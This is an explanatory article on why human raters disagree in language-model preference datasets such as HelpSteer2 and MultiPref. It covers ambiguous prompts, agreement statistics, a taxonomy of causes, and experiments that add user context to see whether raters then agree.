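# Annotator disagreement over ambiguous prompts in human preference data

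## How an ambiguous prompt divides the people who rate responses

Human preference data come from raters (many papers write "annotators" or "labellers") who read a prompt and two responses from a language model and mark which response is better. Developers use large collections of these comparisons to train chatbots. Raters often disagree, partly because some prompts are ambiguous. Competent raters can interpret such a prompt differently, and each then chooses the response that fits their own interpretation.

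*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. The prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program that people often control by typing commands after the characters "postgres=#". In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable PostgreSQL server. In the other, it agrees to pretend, then writes "postgres=#" and "Now what?"

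Suppose one rater reads the prompt as a request for role play, perhaps for a lesson on databases. He finds the self-description adequate and the bare command prompt incomplete. Another rater thinks the prompt's author wants to practise database commands. She prefers the command prompt because she can type a query after "postgres=#", which the speech about scalability doesn't let her do. Both have read both responses properly, and the prompt's six words don't settle which of them is right. Zhang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the disputed pairs they examined to prompts of this kind.

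### How a choice becomes training data

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents on six families of models, reports that most of the prompts for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, came from people using OpenAI's interface. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, the data vendor Scale AI wrote about half of the 10,459 prompts, and templates generated the rest. In both projects, raters judged responses to somebody else's request.

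In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by contrast, crowdworkers rated responses to their own messages, so they knew what they had meant. They typed a message, saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from there. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats it as an open question whether the same person should write the prompts and rate the responses. Using different people may guard against sycophancy, since people may reward a response for agreeing with them. But a long conversation is hard to run if the person writing the prompts cannot choose which response continues it. Even when the same person does both, a record of the prompt and the choice does not include what that person meant.

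The pool of raters can be small. Roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data when the company chose its preferred workers, and InstructGPT had 40 contractors, more than half of them in Southeast Asia. With so few raters, one person's habit of reading a certain kind of request in a certain way can affect much of the dataset. Other pools are larger, such as HelpSteer2's, which had about 1,000 people.

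The rating format also varies. Anthropic's interface had an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint and so no ties. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time. HelpSteer2's raters gave each response its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores serves as the preference. Raters for NVIDIA's later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) were asked to justify their scores in two to ten sentences, where they could mention how they understood the prompt.

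Most of this detail disappears before training. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference and treated the rest as equal, yes-or-no choices. When several people have rated the same pair, developers usually take a majority vote, as Zhang and colleagues note. If three of five raters prefer the simulated terminal, the dataset lists it as the winner, just as it would if all five did.

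The developer next trains a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. The standard assumption behind it is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Suppose the reward model gives the self-description 1.5 and the simulated terminal 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater picks the self-description. The training penalty for each recorded choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the self-description and 1.31 if the rater picked the terminal. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small. In reinforcement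 learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### The rater has to guess what the author meant

The Bradley–Terry formula has one score for each response and no term for what the rater took the prompt to mean. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put that term in. In their account a user starts with an intent, $i$, and writes a prompt that expresses only part of it. The rater works backwards from the prompt to a likely intent, or to a spread of likely intents, and compares the responses in that light. For a single intent the probability becomes

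$$P(A \succ B \mid i) = \sigma\big(u(i, A) - u(i, B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function and $u(i, A)$ is how useful response A is to someone with intent $i$.

The PostgreSQL pair can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the self-description is worth 2 more than the terminal response if the author wants role play, and 2 less if the author wants to practise commands. A rater who infers role play then picks the self-description with probability 0.88, and a rater who infers practice picks it with probability 0.12. Each rater picks the worse response, given their own reading of the task, only about one time in eight. Yet if half the raters infer each intent, the votes split evenly. An auditor who saw only the votes might conclude that the two responses were equally good, or that the raters were guessing.

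Pitis and colleagues think that many preference questions, "perhaps most", ask for a judgement that some further fact could reverse, such as whether the person asking a medical question is a doctor or which country the person asking about etiquette lives in. They support this with examples rather than a count, so "most" is best read as a conjecture.

Instructions do not always ask raters to consider what the prompt's author wanted. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, told raters that "helpful" meant "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Anthropic likewise let its crowdworkers rely largely on their own intuitions about helpfulness. This is a reasonable way to collect a variety of opinions, but raters may substitute their own purposes for the author's. Lambert's raters could research an unfamiliar topic or skip the task, which helps a rater who has never heard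 of PostgreSQL but does little for one who knows it well and sees two things the author might want. It is also uncertain how closely paid raters follow their instructions. A 2025 version of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leaves open whether they apply the stated preferences or their own values.

### Four causes of a split vote

Raters disagree because they interpret the prompt differently, differ in taste or values, misjudge a response, or do not pay attention. These causes call for different remedies, and a useful way to tell them apart is to ask what would lead the raters to agree.

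When raters disagree because they read a prompt differently, they lack information about the request. If both PostgreSQL raters knew that the author wanted to practise commands, they should both choose the terminal.

Even when a prompt is clear, raters can disagree because their tastes differ. Another prompt in the collection that Zhang and colleagues studied asks for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The request is odd but clear, and both responses were recipes in nonsense verse, yet raters liked different ones. Differences in values can also divide people over a clear text. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use the example "I hate boomers", a sentence whose meaning is clear but which only some people consider hate speech. They separate such cases from ambiguous ones, in which the reader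 lacks information needed to make the judgement. After examining the experimental set-ups of 64 papers, they concluded that researchers had neglected this distinction.

Errors arise when a rater misjudges what is on the screen. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. A rater who clicks the link and a rater who doesn't may choose differently even if they read the prompt the same way and have the same preferences. Pointing out the dead link should resolve the disagreement. Inattention is a separate cause. A rater who skims, tires or moves the slider the wrong way might well choose differently if shown the same pair again.

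The wording of these categories matters to people who run rating projects, because "error" usually means a departure from the guidelines. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), an interview study of annotation work, used that definition with its interviewees. It called an annotation ambiguous if the instructions were under-specified and several answers could be correct, and subjective if the correct answer depended on personal values, feelings, tastes or opinions. Under these definitions, neither PostgreSQL rater made an error.

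It is not always clear whether raters disagree because they read a prompt differently or because their tastes differ. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wants an explanation. One response brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other is less technical. Zhang and colleagues class the disagreement as one of complexity, which they treat as part of response style and attribute mainly to individual taste. Pitis and colleagues would say that the better explanation depends on the user's education. They would call the prompt underspecified, because its request is clear but it omits information that a good answer depends on. Their view is more practical for someone repairing a dataset, since the prompt's author can state their level of education and the raters can then use it.

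### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. It flatters them, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater picks each option, then

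$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

If two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs and each chooses response A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If A is always the longer response and both raters choose it 80 times out of 100, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The same 70% agreement then gives a kappa of only (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, because the raters' shared preference for longer responses accounts for nearly all of their agreement.

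Researchers often measure agreement on rating scales with a weighted kappa, which counts a wide gap between two raters as worse than a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. Both are low, but researchers cannot tell from kappa which of the four causes lowered them.

Early RLHF researchers knew that agreement was poor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), from OpenAI, has a section headed "Ambiguous tasks make labeling hard". Its raters had to pick the best of four summaries, each of which might have a different fault, and this made consistent labelling "difficult for honest labelers (including the authors!)". The difficulty came more from the question than from the text to be summarised, because raters had to decide for themselves how to weigh accuracy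 against coverage or grammar. The researchers doubted that averaging more labels would be enough, and suggested asking people to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction.

Later work supports part of that diagnosis. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, 69.00% when asked only about helpfulness, and 66.53% when asked only about safety. Narrower questions raised agreement, but crowdworkers still disagreed on about three in ten helpfulness comparisons.

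Pitis and colleagues report similar figures, with typical agreement of about 65% on two-way choices, and Anthropic found about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. InstructGPT's raters agreed more often, at 72.6%, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that OpenAI had screened them partly for agreement with its researchers. Such screening can remove careless raters, but it can also select people who guess a prompt author's intent the way the researchers do, which raises agreement without making the guesses more accurate.

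High agreement among raters can also mislead. In the 2019 summarisation experiment, raters preferred summaries from a model that mostly copied whole sentences from the posts over human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts tested. The researchers thought the raters had not evaluated the quality they wanted measured, and suggested that raters could work quickly by mainly checking for copying.

### What raters were told about unclear prompts

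OpenAI's team considered unclear requests when it built InstructGPT. Chalkidis quotes the team's definition of helpfulness, under which a model "should follow instructions, but also infer intention". A rater who applies this definition also has to infer the intention, and two raters can infer different ones. The team revised its guidelines during the project, and Lambert drew on the public version for his own instructions.

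NVIDIA's team met the same difficulty with HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465, and the team later clarified for its vendor how raters should score helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear. It also made several other changes, so the effect of that clarification alone is unknown. The team finally kept only responses whose helpfulness scores were within two points of each other, which removed about 10% of the samples. This kind of filter can discard the pairs that would reveal an ambiguous prompt. Zhang and colleagues needed the individual ratings, including those for the excluded pairs, to study the disagreements.

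Companies now publish much less about how they handle this. Chalkidis found that most of the available detail came from the early projects, and that documents on newer models focus on test results and new capabilities. OpenAI's papers from GPT-4 onwards give no further detail on how the company selects raters or prompts, and Google's papers on its Gemma models don't cover either. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. He adds that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models' training. Research on why raters disagree therefore relies heavily on a few public datasets, and current commercial practice may be better or worse than those datasets suggest.

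## Counting disagreements and sorting them by cause

An auditor who wants to count disagreements needs each rater's own label. Until recently, public preference datasets had either one rater per pair or only the combined verdict of several. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual labels behind two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They then picked out the pairs on which raters clearly disagreed and read a sample to work out why. Anyone who has the raw labels can repeat the procedure. Counting the disagreements is straightforward, but the causes depend a good deal on the judgement of the coders who assign them.

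### Keeping the labels that developers discard

Developers can raise agreement by removing labels. In *HelpSteer2*, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during the project and reached 0.791 in the published dataset. Clarified guidelines may explain part of the rise, but the team also kept only the three closest labels when up to five people had rated a response, and the vendor removed raters who often disagreed with the others. The published dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

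*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect step by step. Raters compared HelpSteer2's response pairs directly, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The raw kappa was 0.489. The team then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Both increases came from removing data, not from raters changing their judgements.

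If a pair had the judgements −3, −1, 2 and 3, the team would set aside the −3, find that the other three still span four points, and drop the pair. An auditor looking for ambiguous prompts should start with pairs like this one.

### Which pairs count as disputed

For each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs, four raters say which response is better or call a tie, and mark any preference as significant or slight. Two of the four have a graduate degree in the relevant field and two are ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on using preference strength to train reward models. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those NVIDIA filtered out, with three to five raters each. Its preferences are differences between two scores, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

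A pair counts as a diverging preference if raters chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Suppose two raters slightly prefer response A, a third slightly prefers B and a fourth calls a tie. This pair doesn't count because all the preferences are slight. It would count if the third rater significantly preferred B.

By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge, which fits the lower kappa for MultiPref. A stricter rule that required strong preferences on both sides would remove more than half of the diverging pairs. Of 500 MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues held back to test reward models, 178 diverged, but raters significantly preferred opposite responses on only 74. Of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs, 147 diverged and 69 met the stricter rule. A disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the rule is stated.

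The gap between 39% and 24% does not show that MultiPref's prompts divide people more, because a larger panel has more chances to split and the rating formats differ. If each rater independently picks the more popular response 90% of the time, three raters will split on 27% of pairs and four raters on 34%. When two responses had the same helpfulness score in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that raters comparing them directly still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so subtracting scores can hide some disagreements. HelpSteer2's team also brought in two more raters when the first three differed widely, which could have raised its disagreement rate by giving the disputed pairs more chances to diverge. A fairer comparison would draw three labels at random for every pair in both datasets, though the difference in format would remain.

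Some auditors may prefer a graded measure to a yes-or-no rule. *ResponseRank* uses

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{(n_c^+ - n_c^-) + 0.5\,(n_s^+ - n_s^-)}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of raters, $n_c^+$ and $n_s^+$ count the clear and slight preferences for the winning response, and $n_c^-$ and $n_s^-$ count those for the losing one. Four clear preferences for the same response give 1. Two clear preferences on each side give 0, but so do four ties. The score therefore cannot tell a divided panel from an indifferent one, and it is a poor substitute for the selection rule when the aim is to find ambiguous prompts.

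### Ten causes in four classes

Zhang and colleagues based their list of causes on 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. The percentages are shares of diverging pairs.

| Class | Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Task underspecification | Which valid interpretation to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
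| Response style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | How to treat a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
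| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors | Whether a response has a fault, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

The names of two causes can mislead. Coders marked "task underspecification" when the responses addressed "distinct, valid interpretations of the task", a definition that fits ambiguous prompts better than underspecified ones. "Errors" means faults in the responses, which some raters miss or forgive. None of the ten causes, including this one, covers careless rating.

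Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, or about 1.6 causes per pair. Some of this overlap comes from the refusal codes, since a dispute over a refusal can involve both the reason for refusing and the contrast between the two responses.

The mix of causes also depends on where the prompts came from. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which helps explain its many disputes over safety and refusals. More than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and the coders found no safety disputes in that dataset. A dataset of coding or medical prompts would probably have a different mix from either.

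### How common are disputes over the reading?

Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the share of all pairs in which task underspecification contributes to disagreement. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge and 20% of those involve underspecification, which gives 0.39 × 0.20, or about 8% of all pairs (roughly 800). For HelpSteer2, the product is 0.24 × 0.22, or about 5% (roughly 600 pairs). These estimates leave out ambiguous prompts on which the raters happened to guess alike or disagreed only slightly.

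These estimates are less precise than they look, because they are probably based on only 50 pairs from each dataset. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many pairs they used, but after drawing up the list, three of them coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to measure their agreement with one another. Nineteen of the twenty percentages in the table are even numbers, as they would be if each pair counted for 2%. The exception is the 5% for comply vs. refuse, which 50 pairs cannot produce, so the sample size remains uncertain.

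If the sample was 50 pairs, MultiPref's 20% is ten pairs. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. For HelpSteer2's 22%, the interval is about 13% to 35%. As shares of all pairs, these intervals become 4% to 13% for MultiPref and 3% to 8% for HelpSteer2, if the overall rates of divergence are exact. A sample of 100 would narrow MultiPref's original interval only to 13% to 29%. An auditor would need to code around 250 diverging pairs to estimate MultiPref's 20% to within about five percentage points either way.

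The coders also disagreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, but this measure counts two coders as agreeing only if they mark exactly the same set of causes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha with MASI distance, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets. If one coder marks verbosity and another marks verbosity and format, the MASI similarity is one third. Alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Both statistics cover the whole list of causes, so they do not measure agreement on underspecification alone, which could be poor even though overall agreement was moderate.

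### Whether the coders found the real causes

The coders inferred causes from the prompts and responses, without asking the raters how they had understood the request. They may therefore have undercounted underspecification, because some disputes they attributed to style may come from different guesses about who is asking and why, as in the one over Schrodinger's cat. Zhang and colleagues' description of complexity mentions responses suited to people with "different backgrounds and goals".

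Length raises the same problem. In their example of a verbosity dispute, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. A rater might prefer the short response if they imagine the user standing in a shop, or the long one if they imagine the user planning an anniversary gift. Disputes over refusals can arise in a similar way. When another user asks about "acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet", one rater may picture an owner about to hit a dog, and another may picture an owner who wants to know which training methods are humane.

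The published shares limit how many disagreements could come from guesses about the user. If every complexity dispute in MultiPref did, between 20% and 30% of diverging pairs would involve some uncertainty about the request, depending on how many pairs have both codes. Adding every verbosity dispute would raise the share to between 38% and 68%. The upper end is surely too high, since some people simply prefer short answers. Reading the pairs will not narrow this wide range much. A better test is to tell raters what the user wanted and see whether they then agree.

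The coders could also have overcounted some causes. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a coder who looks for a difference in length will usually find one, whether or not it affected the raters. A coder may also think of a second reading of the prompt that none of the raters had in mind. The coders read only pairs on which raters disagreed. If they had also coded pairs on which raters agreed, without knowing which were which, they could have checked whether verbosity and ambiguity were more common in the disputed pairs.

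Some disagreements may have no cause that a coder could find in the text. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters are often inconsistent across similar prompts. When a disagreement arises by chance, a coder can easily find a plausible cause for it anyway. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates random from systematic variation. It also groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and includes interface design among the task factors. The ten causes do not cover the interface or the instructions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors, but a coding scheme with no category for careless or random choices cannot really establish that.

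A rater's own explanation is probably a better guide to how they read the prompt than a coder's guess, though people's accounts of their own choices are fallible. Wang and colleagues asked their raters to justify each preference in writing, and a coder could search these justifications for remarks about what the user wanted. But the team filtered out many of the pairs for which the justifications would be most useful.

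### Do the same pairs stay disputed?

A prompt that really has two readings should keep dividing people when the task format changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in their CoMeDi workshop paper *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how far disagreements persist across formats. They used 720 items, half from Anthropic's helpfulness set and half from its harmlessness set, each with two responses. The 33 raters were graduate students in computer science. Two students rated each item in two formats at different times, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better response and marking it as a little or much better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

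Dsouza and Kovatchev call an item "ambiguous" if its two raters were at least three points apart. This measures disagreement but does not show that anyone read the prompt differently. In the comparison format, where judgements run from −2 to 2, a gap of three requires opposite choices with at least one strong preference. For two raters, this is the same as the rule for diverging preferences. It picked out 13% of the items in that format. In the scoring format, 9.8% of ratings were that far apart.

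Annotators mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25, where 0 means no shared items and 1 means identical sets. Unrelated sets would have an overlap of about 0.11, assuming both rates are shares of the 720 items. So some items tend to divide people in both formats, but not many. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous", and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

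Part of this result probably comes from inconsistent ratings. The students' preference in one format matched their own preference in the other only 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie counts as a match with anything. With two raters per item and a high threshold, small changes in their answers will move many items in or out of the disputed set. The format may also change how people read a prompt. Someone who sees only the PostgreSQL self-description might never think of a simulated terminal, while someone who sees both responses learns that the prompt allows either. In that case the prompt is ambiguous in both formats, but the disagreement appears in only one.

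Even so, the low overlap is a reason not to treat every diverging pair as evidence of an ambiguous prompt. It also makes the figures for the two datasets harder to compare, since MultiPref used direct comparisons and HelpSteer2 used scores.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also examined disagreements between pairs of language models, inferring each model's preference from the probability it assigned to each response. The overlap with the human disputes was below 0.07. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the LLM judges developers use today, so the result may not hold for current judges. It is still a reason to check whether models' disagreements match human ones before using them to find disputed prompts.

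### A short coding guide

An auditor can adapt the procedure of Zhang and colleagues to avoid some of these problems:

1. Keep every label, including those that quality control would remove, together with the rater's identity and the strength of the preference. Check whether a few raters account for most of the splits.
2. Select the diverging pairs, and report the selection rule and the number of raters per pair.
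3. Draw a random sample and mix in some pairs on which raters agreed. Do not show the coders the votes.
4. Have coders read the prompt before the responses and write down each thing that a competent reader could take it to ask for.
5. Then have them read the responses and complete this sentence: "The raters would probably agree if they knew that ...". A fact about the user's request points to an ambiguous prompt, and a fact about the user's situation or expertise points to an underspecified one. A fact about a response points to an error. If no fact would help, code the dispute as taste or values.
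6. Allow several codes for one pair, and include a code for "no visible cause".
7. Have two people code each pair separately, and report their agreement for each cause.

In their table, Zhang and colleagues illustrate disputes over capabilities with two responses to the prompt "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". The first says that it is not possible to evaluate the expression, and the second offers a possible interpretation. A coder following the guide would first note that the user probably wants the answer to 3 × 9 − 7, which is 20, but may be testing whether the model will say that it cannot parse garbled text. A rater who chose the first response may have had the test in mind, and would probably switch on learning that the user wanted the answer. The coder should therefore mark the pair for both ambiguity in the prompt and capabilities. If the second response gets the calculation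 wrong, the pair also needs the code for an error.

The other prompt asks whether there is an efficient algorithm for finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo *n*, a number whose powers produce every member of the group. Both responses say yes, but the first names the Pollard rho algorithm and the second names the sieve of Eratosthenes. Pollard rho is best known for factoring numbers and the sieve lists primes, so neither finds a generator on its own. The request is clear, and knowing more about the user would not make either response correct. A rater who knows some number theory might still prefer the first response, because factoring is usually the hard part of finding a generator. Raters without that knowledge may have gone by how confident or readable the explanations were. The coder should mark this pair as an error and leave the prompt's wording unchanged.

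## Testing whether added context makes raters agree

If raters disagree because they interpret a prompt differently, telling all of them what the user meant should bring their choices closer together. Any remaining disagreement should come mostly from taste, error or carelessness. With this test, researchers change what raters know and measure the effect, so they don't have to rely on a coder's guess about why the raters disagreed.

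The invented numbers for the PostgreSQL pair illustrate what the test might find. When half the raters infer role play and half infer practice, two raters picked at random agree 50% of the time. Once both know that the user wants to practise commands, each picks the simulated terminal with probability 0.88, and they agree about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). More information about the user's intent would not remove the remaining 21% disagreement.

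The test has worked well on short texts. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), crowdworkers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.12 on ambiguous examples and rose to 0.67 on versions that spelled out a single reading. When the researchers listed the possible readings, on average 93.7% of crowdworkers accepted every true reading as plausible. Chatbot responses are a harder case because people can still prefer different responses when the request is clear.

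### What the queries left out

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested adding context to questions that people ask chatbots. They first had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, allowing several labels per query.

| Type of query | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.87% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.27% |
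| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.69% |
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.17% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27.46% |

The 1.87% is about 67 queries. It is far below the 20% and 22% of disputed pairs that Zhang and colleagues' coders attributed to underspecification, but those coders looked only at disputed pairs and could see both responses. GPT-4o was given only the query, and might well have classified "Pretend you are a postgresql server" as open-ended.

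### How the experiment supplied context

Malaviya and colleagues wrote context as follow-up questions with answers. For a user making pumpkin pie for the first time, the questions cover dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. The answers might be gluten-free, eight to ten servings and under an hour.

Language models produced all of the added context. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each decided which queries needed context, and all three chose the same 1,881. For each query, the researchers took the questions that one of these models had written and kept those that all three considered important, an average of 9.32. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question, keeping the answers consistent with one another.

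The experiment had three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the raters saw the context. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, the models saw it too and could tailor their answers. Each setting used 100 examples for each of three pairs of models, with three human raters per example, for 2,700 ratings in total. Raters chose a response or called a tie, and explained why. Five LLM judges also compared the responses for each pair of models.

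### Human raters agreed slightly more

The table gives percentage agreement with ties counted as an answer. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the setting with no context (p < 0.05). Leaving out ties would raise every figure by less than three points and would not change which differences are significant.

| Raters | Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
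|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.67 | 75.00 | 76.00 |
| Human | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 65.99 | 71.33 | 74.67† |
| Human | Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.33 | 74.00 | 75.33 |
| LLM judges | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.03 | 78.34† | 74.51† |
| LLM judges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 64.00 | 74.57† | 74.93† |
| LLM judges | Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.22 | 80.98† | 75.94† |

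Two versions of the paper differ on whether these figures include ties. The figures appear to include them, since 70.67% is 212 out of 300 and raters cast 300 votes on that pair of models. The versions also differ on one human result. For Gemma and Jamba, when both raters and models had context, one version reports 75.33% and the other 74.33%.

Agreement among human raters rose in every comparison, but the gain was significant only for Claude versus Llama, and only when the models had context as well as the raters. A 2025 summary by Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, also called *Contextualized Evaluations*, therefore overstates the result when it describes a significant improvement among both human and AI evaluators.

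The small sample is part of the reason. With 100 examples per condition, each human gain has a 95% margin of error of roughly six percentage points. When only raters had context, the average gain across the three pairs of models was about 4 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 7. Context probably helped, though perhaps not by much.

### What the agreement figure measures

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement with the majority label, which is the share of raters who gave the most common answer for each example, averaged across examples. An example scores 100% if all three raters agree, 67% if they split two to one, and 33% if one picks A, one picks B and one calls a tie.

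This measure gives high figures even when agreement is low. Three raters choosing between A and B at random would average 75%, because they would be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The figures in the table therefore can't be compared with the roughly 65% agreement typical between pairs of raters.

The published win rates exclude examples with no majority, so they can be used to work out how the votes changed. GPT-4o's human win rate without context, 40.24%, is 33 wins in 82 examples. That leaves 18 examples on which the three raters gave three different answers, and the agreement figure implies that they were unanimous on 30. With context, three-way splits fell to 7, but unanimous examples rose only to 32. The change was similar for Gemma and Jamba, where three-way splits fell from 15 to 10 and unanimous examples rose from 29 to 32. Unanimity rose substantially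 only for Claude and Llama, from 17 or 18 examples to 29. So for two of the three pairs of models, context mainly turned three-way splits into two-to-one splits, and the raters still disagreed on most examples.

### How much of the disagreement did context remove?

For GPT-4o and Gemini, human agreement without context fell 29.33 points short of 100%. Giving raters context recovered 4.33 of those points, or 15% of the shortfall. The share was 16% for Claude and Llama and 9% for Gemma and Jamba. When the models had context too, the shares were 18% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 26% for Claude and Llama, and either 10% or 14% for Gemma and Jamba, depending on the version of the paper.

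The 9% to 16% range is not a reliable estimate of how much disagreement different readings cause, because it is calculated as if 100% agreement were reachable. People don't always agree even with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters who repeated 75 comparisons after three days preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. If three raters could reach at most 90% on the majority measure, the same 4.33 points would be 22% of the shortfall for GPT-4o and Gemini.

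The figures with context for both are even less suitable, because the responses changed as well. On average, responses met about five of the follow-up answers without context and between seven and eight with it. The gap between the two responses in a pair also fell, from between 1.3 and 1.9 answers to about 1. Agreement might therefore rise because of the new responses, even if raters' understanding of the request had no further effect.

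### Why LLM judges gained more

When only the judges had context, agreement among LLM judges rose by 8 to 11 points, and all the gains were significant. Their Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.47 for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 0.17 to 0.38 for Claude and Llama, and from 0.37 to 0.52 for Gemma and Jamba. These judges date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

Some of that gain probably came from the instructions. Without context, the judges only had to say which response was better, but with context they had to check each follow-up answer and choose the response that incorporated more of them, which is close to counting. Ties almost disappeared. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the share of majority votes for a tie fell from 7.92% to 0.27%. Human raters showed no such pattern, and their tie rate for Claude and Llama rose from 3.75% to 17.65%.

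### Winners and reasons

Context can also change which model wins. LLM judges preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without context, but preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with it. They also preferred Gemma to Jamba by 55% to 39% without context, but preferred Jamba by 53% to 47% with it.

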